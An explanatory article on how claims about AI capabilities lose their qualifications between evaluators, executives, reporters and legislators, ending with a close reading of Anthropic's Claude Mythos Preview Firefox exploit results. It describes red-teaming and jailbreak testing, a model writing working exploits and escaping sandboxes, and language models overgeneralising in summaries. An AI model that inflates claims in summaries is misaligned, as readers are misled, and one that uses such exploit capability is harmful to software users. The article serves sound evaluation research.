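# How claims about AI capabilities change between lab researchers, executives and policymakers

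## What a capability claim contains and who passes it on

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do, or about the danger its abilities pose. Many claims begin with a test, in which the company that built the model or an outside laboratory gives it tasks and counts how many it completes. The result holds for that model, those tasks and that way of counting. By the time a legislator hears the result, several people have retold it and may have left out its qualifications (the conditions, limits and doubts). Other claims are forecasts not based on a test, and these lose their qualifications too.

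In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company was building tools that could "one day" help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). At the next hearing in the series, two months later, chairman Richard Blumenthal said of AI that "there are enormously productive uses" and listed curing cancer first (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, July volume, 2024).

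Blumenthal's July sentence about curing cancer left out Altman's statement in May that his systems could not yet do it, but it kept some of the doubt by going on to speak of "potentially productive uses". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, pairs the two remarks but stops quoting Blumenthal before "potentially". Blumenthal did not take the phrase from Altman, since he had already mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in May, before Altman spoke.

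### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is any organised test of what a model does, such as a set of exam questions or a simulated job. It can also be a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. Researchers long used benchmarks mainly to compare methods of building AI. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Olawale Salaudeen and three colleagues observe that people now treat benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without evidence that the proxy is valid.

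*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, using prompts, tools, time and computing power. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a weak model's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a safety card. It is often the first public document to include both a test score and a judgement about danger.

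A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. In the announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw grouped such thresholds with "if-then" safety commitments, under which a company must take a specified action if its model has a specified ability. So if a system card places a model below the threshold, the developer can delay the extra safeguards.

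### The eight parts of a full restatement

A claim needs eight parts for a reader to know what it means without guessing. A version that states all eight is a *full restatement*. In an invented example, a company tests a model called Larch 3 on breaking into computer networks.

| Part | The invented result | What a reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The 4 March checkpoint (one saved version from training), altered so that it does not refuse | The product on sale would do this if asked |
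| Task | Take over a simulated office network of twelve machines | Any network, of any size |
| Conditions | Old software with known flaws; nobody watching for intruders | A network with working defences |
| Help given | Hacking tools, a map of the network, eight hours per attempt | The model worked unaided |
| Measure of success | The model obtains the administrator's password | It stole files or shut the network down |
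| Number of trials | Three successes in ten attempts | It succeeds whenever it tries |
| Comparison | The previous model: none in ten. Two human professionals with the same help: both succeeded | Nothing and nobody could do this before |
| Conclusion, with its doubt | Larch 3 can sometimes take over small, undefended networks; defended ones remain an open question | Ordinary companies are now exposed |

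The headline version is "Larch 3 can take over a company network". A spokesperson could defend every word, but a reader who knew only that sentence would guess wrong about nearly everything in the right-hand column.

Those assumptions all make the model look stronger or more dangerous, but a missing part of a claim can also make it look weaker or safer. Suppose the testers had used the version on sale, and it had refused to attack anything. "Larch 3 scored zero" would then show only that its safeguards had worked during the test. Anyone with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should refuse, might get a very different result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, warns that results only from safeguarded models make those models look less dangerous than they may prove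 after release.

Three successes in ten trials is weak evidence, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The comparison with the older model is weak too. If the two models were equally able and three of the twenty attempts happened to succeed, all three successes would come from the new model about one time in ten. But "it usually fails" would also mislead, because an attacker may need only one success. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one. For real benchmarks, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, offer a statistical method that estimates both the uncertainty in a score and the difficulty of each question.

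The measure of success can change while the name of the test stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues mention ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, which OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions for the system card of its o3 model. OpenAI said it wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, which seems sensible. But someone who compared the new score with older multiple-choice scores without knowing of the change could easily underrate the model.

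Comparisons with humans are misleading when the writer doesn't say who the humans were. "Above human average" means something different if the humans were virologists than if they were undergraduates.

The conclusion is the hardest part to check, because it usually goes beyond what anyone measured. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a *criterion*, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a *construct*, which it cannot (such as intelligence). High marks in arithmetic support the claim "this model can be used as a calculator" but hardly support "this model is intelligent". Stanford HAI's three questions for policymakers follow from this distinction: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

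A test may also give stronger evidence against a capability than for it, or the reverse, and a claim such as "The model scored 70%" leaves this out. In a sample entry that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, a mark below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, but a mark above 60% is only minor evidence for it, because the test is easier than the real work.

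The STREAM checklist has 28 criteria, which the team refined with comments from 23 outside experts, and it supports all eight parts. The criteria cover the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation, the scoring, the number of runs, a human baseline or some other comparison, and what finding would overturn the conclusion. The checklist assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test would pass if it were fully described.

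Published results often lack some of this detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring rule. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one detail needed to rerun the test was missing. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, every entry lacked the test plan and the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied about 17% of them.

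The most common gaps were technical settings, such as the cap on the length of an answer. A score published without them may still be accurate, but an outsider cannot repeat the test from the published entry. There is also no settled format for reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

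### The route and the people on it

A capability claim usually passes from the test team to the people who write the system card, then to communications staff, executives, the press, legislative staff and officials. Each group needs something different from the same result.

The *test team* needs a result that someone else could reproduce. Reuel and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with evaluations, and nearly all the technical interviewees brought up reproducibility. The team also needs time, which it may not get. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working under intense pressure from commercial release schedules.

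A developer writing a system card must decide whether its results, taken together, put the model over a threshold. It must also withhold anything that would help someone make a weapon, so a missing detail does not always mean carelessness. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

*Communications staff* need a sentence that can stand alone. Politicians employ them as well as companies, and there is a small example from Blumenthal's own office. In July he told the subcommittee that "as much as I may tell people" about the enormous good in AI, what holds their attention is the image of a machine out of control. In the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the quotation begins "There is enormous good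 here". An aside about what he tells constituents has become a flat assertion. (Staff may have worked from a prepared text, in which case nobody trimmed anything.)

*Executives* need to explain where the technology is going, since customers, investors and senators ask them. So they introduce predictions that no present test could confirm.

*Reporters* need a quotation that fits the story. Altman had spoken of tools that "one day can help us" address big problems. The German broadcaster DW, in *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, reported that he believed generative AI "will one day" address them, replacing "can help" with "will". A missing full stop can also change a claim. In the official record of the May hearing, Blumenthal says that the advances in AI "are real and present", and then starts a new sentence about the promises of curing cancer. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*,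 a rush version published the same day, ran the two sentences together, so that the advances "are real and present the promises of curing cancer". Hendrix told readers to check quotations against the video.

*Legislative staff* need a point that their member can understand and use within minutes. All the policy people Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical material. They also wanted to know whether a score was reported by the developer or by somebody independent. The sample is small, but these preferences are plausible.

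*Officials*, finally, need grounds for deciding whether to license a model, restrict it, buy it or leave it alone. A success rate of "somewhere between 7% and 65%" is hard to turn into a yes-or-no answer.

Many claims take a shorter route. At the July hearing, Blumenthal recalled a conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how the company had tested Claude 2 for biological dangers with leading biosecurity experts. He thought Amodei might also have mentioned another company that used graduate students instead. Amodei did not want to "call out" anyone, so the other company went unnamed and the public could not check the comparison. A claim can also start inside government. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists national security evaluations among the work of the agency's AI centre, which coordinates several agencies in testing models for cyber, chemical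 and biological capabilities.

Policymakers can also influence what developers measure and report. In May, Blumenthal asked Altman whether independent laboratories should provide scorecards or "nutrition labels" for AI. Altman called it a great idea and said companies should also publish their own test results before release, including the model's strengths and weaknesses. When enough legislators ask for the same information, developers have a reason to measure it and include it in their next report, whether or not their researchers would have chosen it.

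### Inflation, deflation and compression

*Inflation* occurs when a later version of a claim is stronger than the evidence supports, and *deflation* occurs when it is weaker. The comparison is with the evidence, not the earlier wording, so a later speaker who has better results may rightly make a stronger claim than the first speaker did.

*Compression* is shortening a claim so that its qualifications drop out. It often causes inflation or deflation. "Larch 3 can take over a company network" and "Larch 3 fails most of the time" both compress the invented result. The first inflates it, while the second deflates it for anyone worried about a patient attacker.

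At the July hearing, for example, Blumenthal told his witnesses that "all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI, and that it was perhaps only a couple of years away. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of the witnesses, replied that there was a lot of uncertainty, and that it could take a few years or "a couple of decades". Blumenthal had left out the far end of that range.

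In May, by contrast, a claim became weaker when it was repeated. Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and it was another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Because the original statement was an opinion and not a test result, Blumenthal's interpretation should be compared with Altman's own words, which described a much greater threat than unemployment.

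None of the three terms implies an intent to deceive. Salaudeen and colleagues allow that companies and researchers may overstate a model's capabilities "intentionally or unintentionally", and readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone. Bengio's written testimony included his doubts, but Blumenthal misstated them to Bengio himself, who was bound to notice, so the error looks much more like haste than a deliberate attempt to mislead.

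## Why qualifications disappear: evidence from organisations, press offices and retelling experiments

Haste may explain why Blumenthal left out Bengio's doubts, but people drop doubts in much the same way when they repeat claims in other fields, where researchers have studied the problem for far longer. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI: nuclear missiles, the space shuttle, climate models, British health news, and experiments in which volunteers repeat what they have heard. Some of it probably applies to AI, and some may not.

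### Doubt inside organisations

In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient then doesn't learn how uncertain the conclusion is. No large organisation could work without this practice, because a director cannot reread every inspection report. But it leaves the recipient with little means of judging whether the conclusion is right. The recipient can check whether it contradicts itself or conflicts with other reports, but otherwise has to trust the person who summarised the evidence, and that person gains influence as a result.

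The testers of the invented Larch 3 know how it failed in seven of its ten attempts, whether it was one command short of success or hopelessly lost. The system card's writer summarises their results as "below the capability threshold". An executive, a reporter and a senator's aide then work from that summary, and none of them can learn about the seven failures from it. If March and Simon are right, the biggest losses should come wherever somebody turns results into a judgement, and later readers can't repair them without going back to the results. The theory doesn't predict whether the judgement will reassure or alarm readers. The reassuring "below the threshold" and the alarming "can take over a company network" both absorb uncertainty.

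A second idea, the *certainty trough*, does give a direction. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed it in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. His curve plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from those who produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among the producers, who have seen the tests go wrong. It dips among people who are committed to the technology and rely on it but don't make it, and this dip is the trough. It rises again among outsiders, who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. One of the outsiders was Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate of 1964. According to a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles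 and "Science Abuse"* (2007), he had long been sceptical of missiles and made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue.

For AI, the curve would put test teams at the near end, where doubt is high. Executives, sales staff and officials who have already committed to buying a system would be in the trough, where doubt is lowest, and academic critics and competitors would be at the far end. The curve therefore predicts that executives will state a claim more confidently than the test team did. Outside critics may sound as doubtful as the test team, though for different reasons.

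MacKenzie's curve has not been tested much, and is a schematic drawing based on several pieces of research. Myanna Lahsen examined it against global climate models, using interviews and participant observation. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because several groups at several sites build such a model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Both problems apply to AI. An engineer who trains a model is only a user of the benchmark that somebody else wrote to test it, and may know less about the benchmark's faults than an outside academic does. The curve is therefore a reason to ask how close a speaker is to the work, but it gives weak grounds for assuming that the builder's doubts are the right ones.

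### The odds of losing a shuttle

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, NASA's engineers and managers held incompatible estimates of the shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss, described the disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that on management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

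He also collected four estimates for the main engines alone. The last column of the table assumes that the risk is the same on every flight and that flights are independent.

| Who | Failure in question | Odds per flight | Chance of at least one in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Loss of the shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Working engineers | Loss of the shuttle | About 1 in 100 | 63% |
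| NASA management | Main engines | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Engineers at Marshall, a NASA centre | Main engines | 1 in 300 | 28% |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 | 63% to 87% |

The engineers expected about one loss in 100 flights, and the managers expected one in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 22% if the engineers were right and about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were.

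The engineers were probably too hopeful as well. A NASA study of the whole programme, described in a 2011 newspaper report relayed by the space news site collectSPACE, put the odds of losing a shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Those estimates may be a little high, since they imply only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a paper from NASA's Johnson Space Center, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It dropped only after accidents had shown engineers what to fix, and eventually fell by almost a factor of ten. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights.

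Management's estimate has also changed in the retelling. In the *Los Angeles Times* report *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of shuttle operations gives the pre-Challenger estimate as 1 in 10,000, ten times the risk Feynman reported, though he may have had a different document in mind.

The certainty trough fits this case only in part. Management was far more confident than the Marshall engineers who reported to it, and the independent consultant was the most doubtful of all, as MacKenzie would expect. Rocketdyne's engineers should have been full of doubt because they built the engines, but they worked for the company selling them and were over thirty times more confident than the Marshall engineers.

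Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure and didn't choose between them. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. He was harsher in the Christian Science Monitor article *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, where he said NASA had either misled Congress and the public on purpose or lacked common sense.

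Two of Feynman's examples show how a warning can become a reassurance without anybody inventing a fact. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials wrote of "a safety factor of three". But the designers had never meant the rings to erode. Feynman argued that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

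The other example concerns the engines' turbine blades. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken right through, and treated cracks as a maintenance problem. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman blamed the launch schedule. He said people relaxed the criteria little by little, "often with apparently logical arguments", to keep flights on time.

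McCaslin and colleagues reported that AI evaluators also work under release schedules, so the same two moves might appear in system cards. A developer could describe a worrying result by how far it falls short of disaster, or redefine a threshold shortly before a model crosses it. Disagreements about risk may be harder to settle in AI than at NASA, where a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets. Most of the dangers in a system card have no such record, so an executive's and a test team's estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand for years without an event to show who was wrong.

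### Press releases and the news that followed

The two estimates inside NASA existed side by side, but with published research an investigator can compare successive versions of the same claim and see where it changed. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) did this for health research. It matched each of the 462 relevant press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 to the journal article behind it and to the news coverage that followed, a total of 668 stories.

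The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, a claim of cause where the study had found only a correlation, and a conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, with "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the article's.

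| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News that had it, if the release did | News that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was in the press release before a journalist saw it. Sumner and colleagues didn't blame press officers either, since scientists help to draft most university releases and approve them. In their preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

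Between 50% and 59% of the exaggerated releases got into the news, depending on the kind of exaggeration, compared with 43% to 52% of the others. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the true advantage could still be as large as about 20 percentage points. Releases with a caveat about cause were covered no less often than those without (69% against 51%), but few releases had one.

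Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under almost the same title, with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were nearly identical. When the release overstated the cause, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when it had not. The result for animal research also held up, but the result for advice did not. News stories exaggerated advice slightly less often when the release had (49% against 60%), a difference that could easily be chance. The definition of exaggerated advice was part of the problem. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which releases with exaggeration were 1.5 times more likely to get coverage, so the comforting result about coverage may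 not hold everywhere.

These are correlations, and some research may invite overstatement from press officers and journalists independently. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested for cause by suggesting changes to press releases. Just before publication, they randomly assigned 312 releases from nine UK press offices to four groups. For one group they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, for another a plain statement of whether the study could show cause, and for a third both. In the fourth group they changed only an irrelevant word. The press offices were free to refuse the changes.

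The trial found a small effect when the groups were compared as randomised. With suggested wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, against 52% without. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, and 15% of stories explained whether the study showed cause, against 10% without the wording. Both of these differences could be due to chance. The gap is much larger when the releases are sorted by what they finally contained. If the release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, against 32% if it didn't. But that comparison ignores the randomisation, so it is again a correlation.

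The randomised effect was probably small because the press offices had already improved. Even without suggestions, 82% of the releases that made a causal claim matched it to the evidence, so the groups barely differed. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider decline. The trial therefore gives some evidence, though weak, that a release's wording influences the headline's. There was no sign that caution reduced coverage, as 55% of releases reached the news either way.

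In the trial, when a press release stated whether the study it described could show cause, about 20% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with almost none when the release did not. A qualification therefore rarely reaches the news unless the press release includes it, and even then most stories omit it.

Applied to AI, these studies suggest checking the company's launch post for the inflated wording before blaming the reporter. DW's rewording of Altman's testimony would belong to the smaller group of cases in which the journalist strengthened the claim. The comparison has two limits. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration against a peer-reviewed article, but a company usually writes both the system card and the launch post, so both may lean the same way, in which case comparing them would understate the exaggeration. AI claims can also bypass the press office when a famous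 chief executive gives interviews about them, which seldom happens with university studies.

### What people keep when they repeat a claim

Much of what legislators learn about AI from laboratories reaches them through conversation. Aides brief them, and executives talk to them directly, as Amodei did to Senator Blumenthal. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on by voice message. Other people heard either the original recording or the retold version, then stated their own beliefs, with money at stake for getting them right. The retellers preserved the forecast much better than the information about its reliability. In a later version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues estimated that the loss of reliability information was more than twice the loss of the claim itself. After retelling,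 reliable and unreliable forecasts changed listeners' beliefs by similar amounts.

Graeber and colleagues found that people leave out a forecast's reliability when retelling it because reliability is less likely to come to mind as they speak. A request to pass on a forecast reminds the speaker of the forecast, but not of how far to trust it. The experiments did not support the explanations that people think reliability is unimportant or find it hard to put into words. The loss also persisted when the experimenters varied what they paid the retellers for. An honest, well-paid aide who fully understands the confidence interval on a benchmark score may therefore still leave it out of a briefing. Retelling should also inflate weak claims more than strong ones, because leaving out reliability removes more doubt from a weak claim.

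Economic forecasts are a fairly good stand-in for AI claims because they are uncertain and somewhat technical. But the participants were volunteers with no reputation at stake, and a briefer who will face the same committee again next month has more reason to remember the uncertainty.

When information passes through several people, each person's own opinion affects what gets passed on. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015, *PNAS*) passed information about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten people. The first person read articles on its benefits and harms and then talked to the second, who talked to the third, and so on. The messages grew shorter and less accurate, and people at the ends of different chains heard quite different things. The sense of how risky triclosan was survived better than the facts did, because people shaped the message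 to fit what they already thought and so influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings became more extreme, even when the starting message contradicted them.

A later experiment, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, used the same set of articles, whose sources ranged from Greenpeace to a cosmetics trade association. The result stated in its title is surprising, since one might expect stressed people to spread more alarm.

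For AI, the triclosan chains suggest that the same test result will come to sound alarming in one office and harmless in another, depending on who works there, and both can happen in the same week. The conditions of the test should be among the first details lost, and the impression of danger or safety should last longest. Messages may not become as distorted when people can look up the original, as a legislative aide can with a public system card. The volunteers in the chains had only what the previous person told them.

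### Summaries written by language models

An aide who looks up the original may ask a chatbot to summarise it. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether such summaries keep the original's qualifications. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the scientific texts being summarised, and looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a finding about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general.

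Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries even when prompted to be accurate. The worst (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026 are several generations newer. The percentages shouldn't be quoted as describing current products, and only a new run of the same comparison would show whether the problem has shrunk. The texts were also scientific research rather than system cards. System cards contain more numbers and often put qualifications in a different chapter from the results they apply to, which might make the qualifications easier to lose. If the bias persists, it would add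 a step in the retelling that tends to make claims too general. This would inflate claims about dangerous abilities, though it could also create false comfort by overgeneralising from "the model failed this test".

### Motive

The changes described so far can happen even when nobody wants to mislead. But many of the people passing on these claims have something to gain, and different motives probably distort a claim in different directions.

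*Commercial gain* should lead developers to exaggerate how useful their AI is and play down its dangers. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a "novelty trap" in which developers have reason to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is, and to play down doubts about safety and reliability, because investors want quick returns. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which got caught cheating on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to get a score it could advertise. But a company may also profit from a reputation for building something frighteningly powerful, so commercial gain could also lead it to exaggerate danger.

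Speakers can also overstate a claim without cheating, by using ambiguous words. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses words such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "reasoning", which have a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. A speaker can benefit from the broad sense and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. Its best example is the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but in its title the method "elicits reasoning". The word may well turn out to be fair, but the researchers themselves had dropped the qualification from the title before the paper was released. LaCroix and colleagues call such ambiguity strategic even where nobody intends to deceive, because it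 is rewarded either way. Their argument is philosophical and, like Thais's, rests on examples, so neither shows how often this happens.

*Fear of blame* can lead speakers to understate or overstate a capability, depending on which mistake their employer or public would punish. A researcher who expects ridicule for overclaiming will understate what a model can do, while a security official who expects an inquiry after a missed attack will overstate it. A developer's safety team fears both kinds of blame. None of the studies above measured this motive, so how strongly it affects claims about AI is a guess.

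The *wish to be heard* should make both warnings and reassurances more definite, since both compete for attention. But someone who wants officials to keep listening can't simply drop the doubt. *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy* (Shackley and Wynne, 1996) found that many climate scientists felt compelled to discuss uncertainty with policymakers but didn't want it to seem a serious challenge to their authority. An AI expert in that position might mention uncertainty in general terms and leave out the particular doubt that would change a decision. The omission would be hard to spot because the claim would still sound careful.

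Press officers seem to fear that caution will lose them coverage, and Sumner and colleagues presume that this is why caveats are so rare. The British studies found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. None of these experiments tested whether legislators are as tolerant of caveats as newspapers are.

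## Restating a claim in full: the cyber results of Claude Mythos Preview

When a test result is turned into a judgement, doubts are lost, and readers can recover them only by returning to the result. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was so skilled at attacking software that only selected partners would get it, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. On the same day it published much of the evidence in a 244-page system card and a separate technical post, which gave the public an unusually good chance to go back to the results.

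The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model "developed working exploits 181 times" for the web browser Firefox, a number that is easy to repeat. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it, for instance to run the attacker's program on somebody else's computer. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts.

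### The Firefox test

"181 times" means little without the number of attempts. Section 3.3.3 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives that number, 250, and most of the other missing details. The card shows its percentages only in charts, but *Section 3*, a web summary of the card's cyber chapter, states them in text. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of trials and at least partially succeeded in 84.0%. Both figures agree with the technical post, since 181 of 250 is 72.4%, and adding the 29 trials in which the model gained only partial control makes 210, or 84.0%.

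| Part | Full restatement of the Firefox claim | Where Anthropic stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Mythos Preview, with its safeguards | Card |
| Task | Attack Firefox 147's JavaScript engine (the part that runs a web page's code) and copy out a secret | Post in outline, card in full |
| Conditions | The engine in a mock-up without the browser's sandbox or other outer defences; Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws | Card; the post puts the missing sandbox in a footnote |
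| Help given | Crashes in 50 categories, which Opus 4.6 had found, and an instruction to start from one category | Card; the post mentions only that Opus 4.6 found the flaws |
| Measure of success | Full marks for running the attacker's code, half marks for a crash that the attacker can steer | Card; the post gives separate counts |
| Number of trials | 250, five for each category | Card |
| Comparison | Opus 4.6 had at least partial success in 15.2% of trials; no human took the test | Card |
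| Conclusion, with its doubt | The model can reliably exploit the weakest of a set of known flaws in an engine without outer defences; a new flaw or a complete browser might be harder | Nowhere in one place |

The testers supplied the crashes, so the result is about exploiting flaws and not about finding them.

None of the 181 exploits had to get past a browser's sandbox, which limits what they show. A sandbox confines the code of a web page, so an attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine normally needs a second exploit to reach the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work the model did escape a browser's sandbox, and the operating system's too, with an attack that combined four vulnerabilities. They withheld the details of unpatched flaws and instead printed cryptographic fingerprints of the documents containing them, including two for browser attacks.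 Anthropic can use a fingerprint to prove later that it had a document in April, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this proves nothing about what the document contains, so for a while outsiders had to take the claim about escaping sandboxes on trust.

### 250 trials and two bugs

Anthropic found that almost every successful run in the 250 trials relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different category of crash. The model could look through all the crashes and choose among them, so the trials were not 250 separate tests of its skill.

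A burglar who starts each night at a different one of fifty doors, then walks to whichever of two doors has a weak lock, might get in on 72% of nights. That wouldn't mean that 72% of the doors were weak. Similarly, 72.4% is a good estimate of how often the model would succeed if given these crashes again, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78%. But most readers care about how often it would succeed with the next batch of Firefox flaws. For that question, the sample is a handful of bugs, and the interval is almost useless.

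Anthropic tested this by running the evaluation again without the crashes from those two bugs.

| Model and measure | All crashes | Without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full code execution | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, any success | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, any success | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, any success | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Anthropic probably ran 250 trials again, since every percentage in the last column works out to a whole number of trials out of 250. If so, full successes fell from 181 to 11.

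The 85.2% figure means that the model usually made at least some progress toward exploiting a Firefox crash. But most of those successes were now partial, and an attacker who can control a crash hasn't yet broken in. The 4.4% figure shows that completed attacks depended heavily on which flaws were available.

Calling 4.4% the real success rate would understate the result, because choosing the best flaw was part of the task and real attackers don't leave the best ones out. It is also unclear how many of the remaining flaws could be fully exploited, since some crashes give an attacker no way to run code. Even 11 complete attacks were more than Anthropic expected of its older models. Across the whole exercise, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of them, and not reliably.

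Any such score depends heavily on the choice of bugs. Sonnet 4.6, another of Anthropic's models, scored nearly three times as high without the two easiest bugs, and overtook Opus 4.6. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had been recognising those two bugs as promising and then wasting its effort on them.

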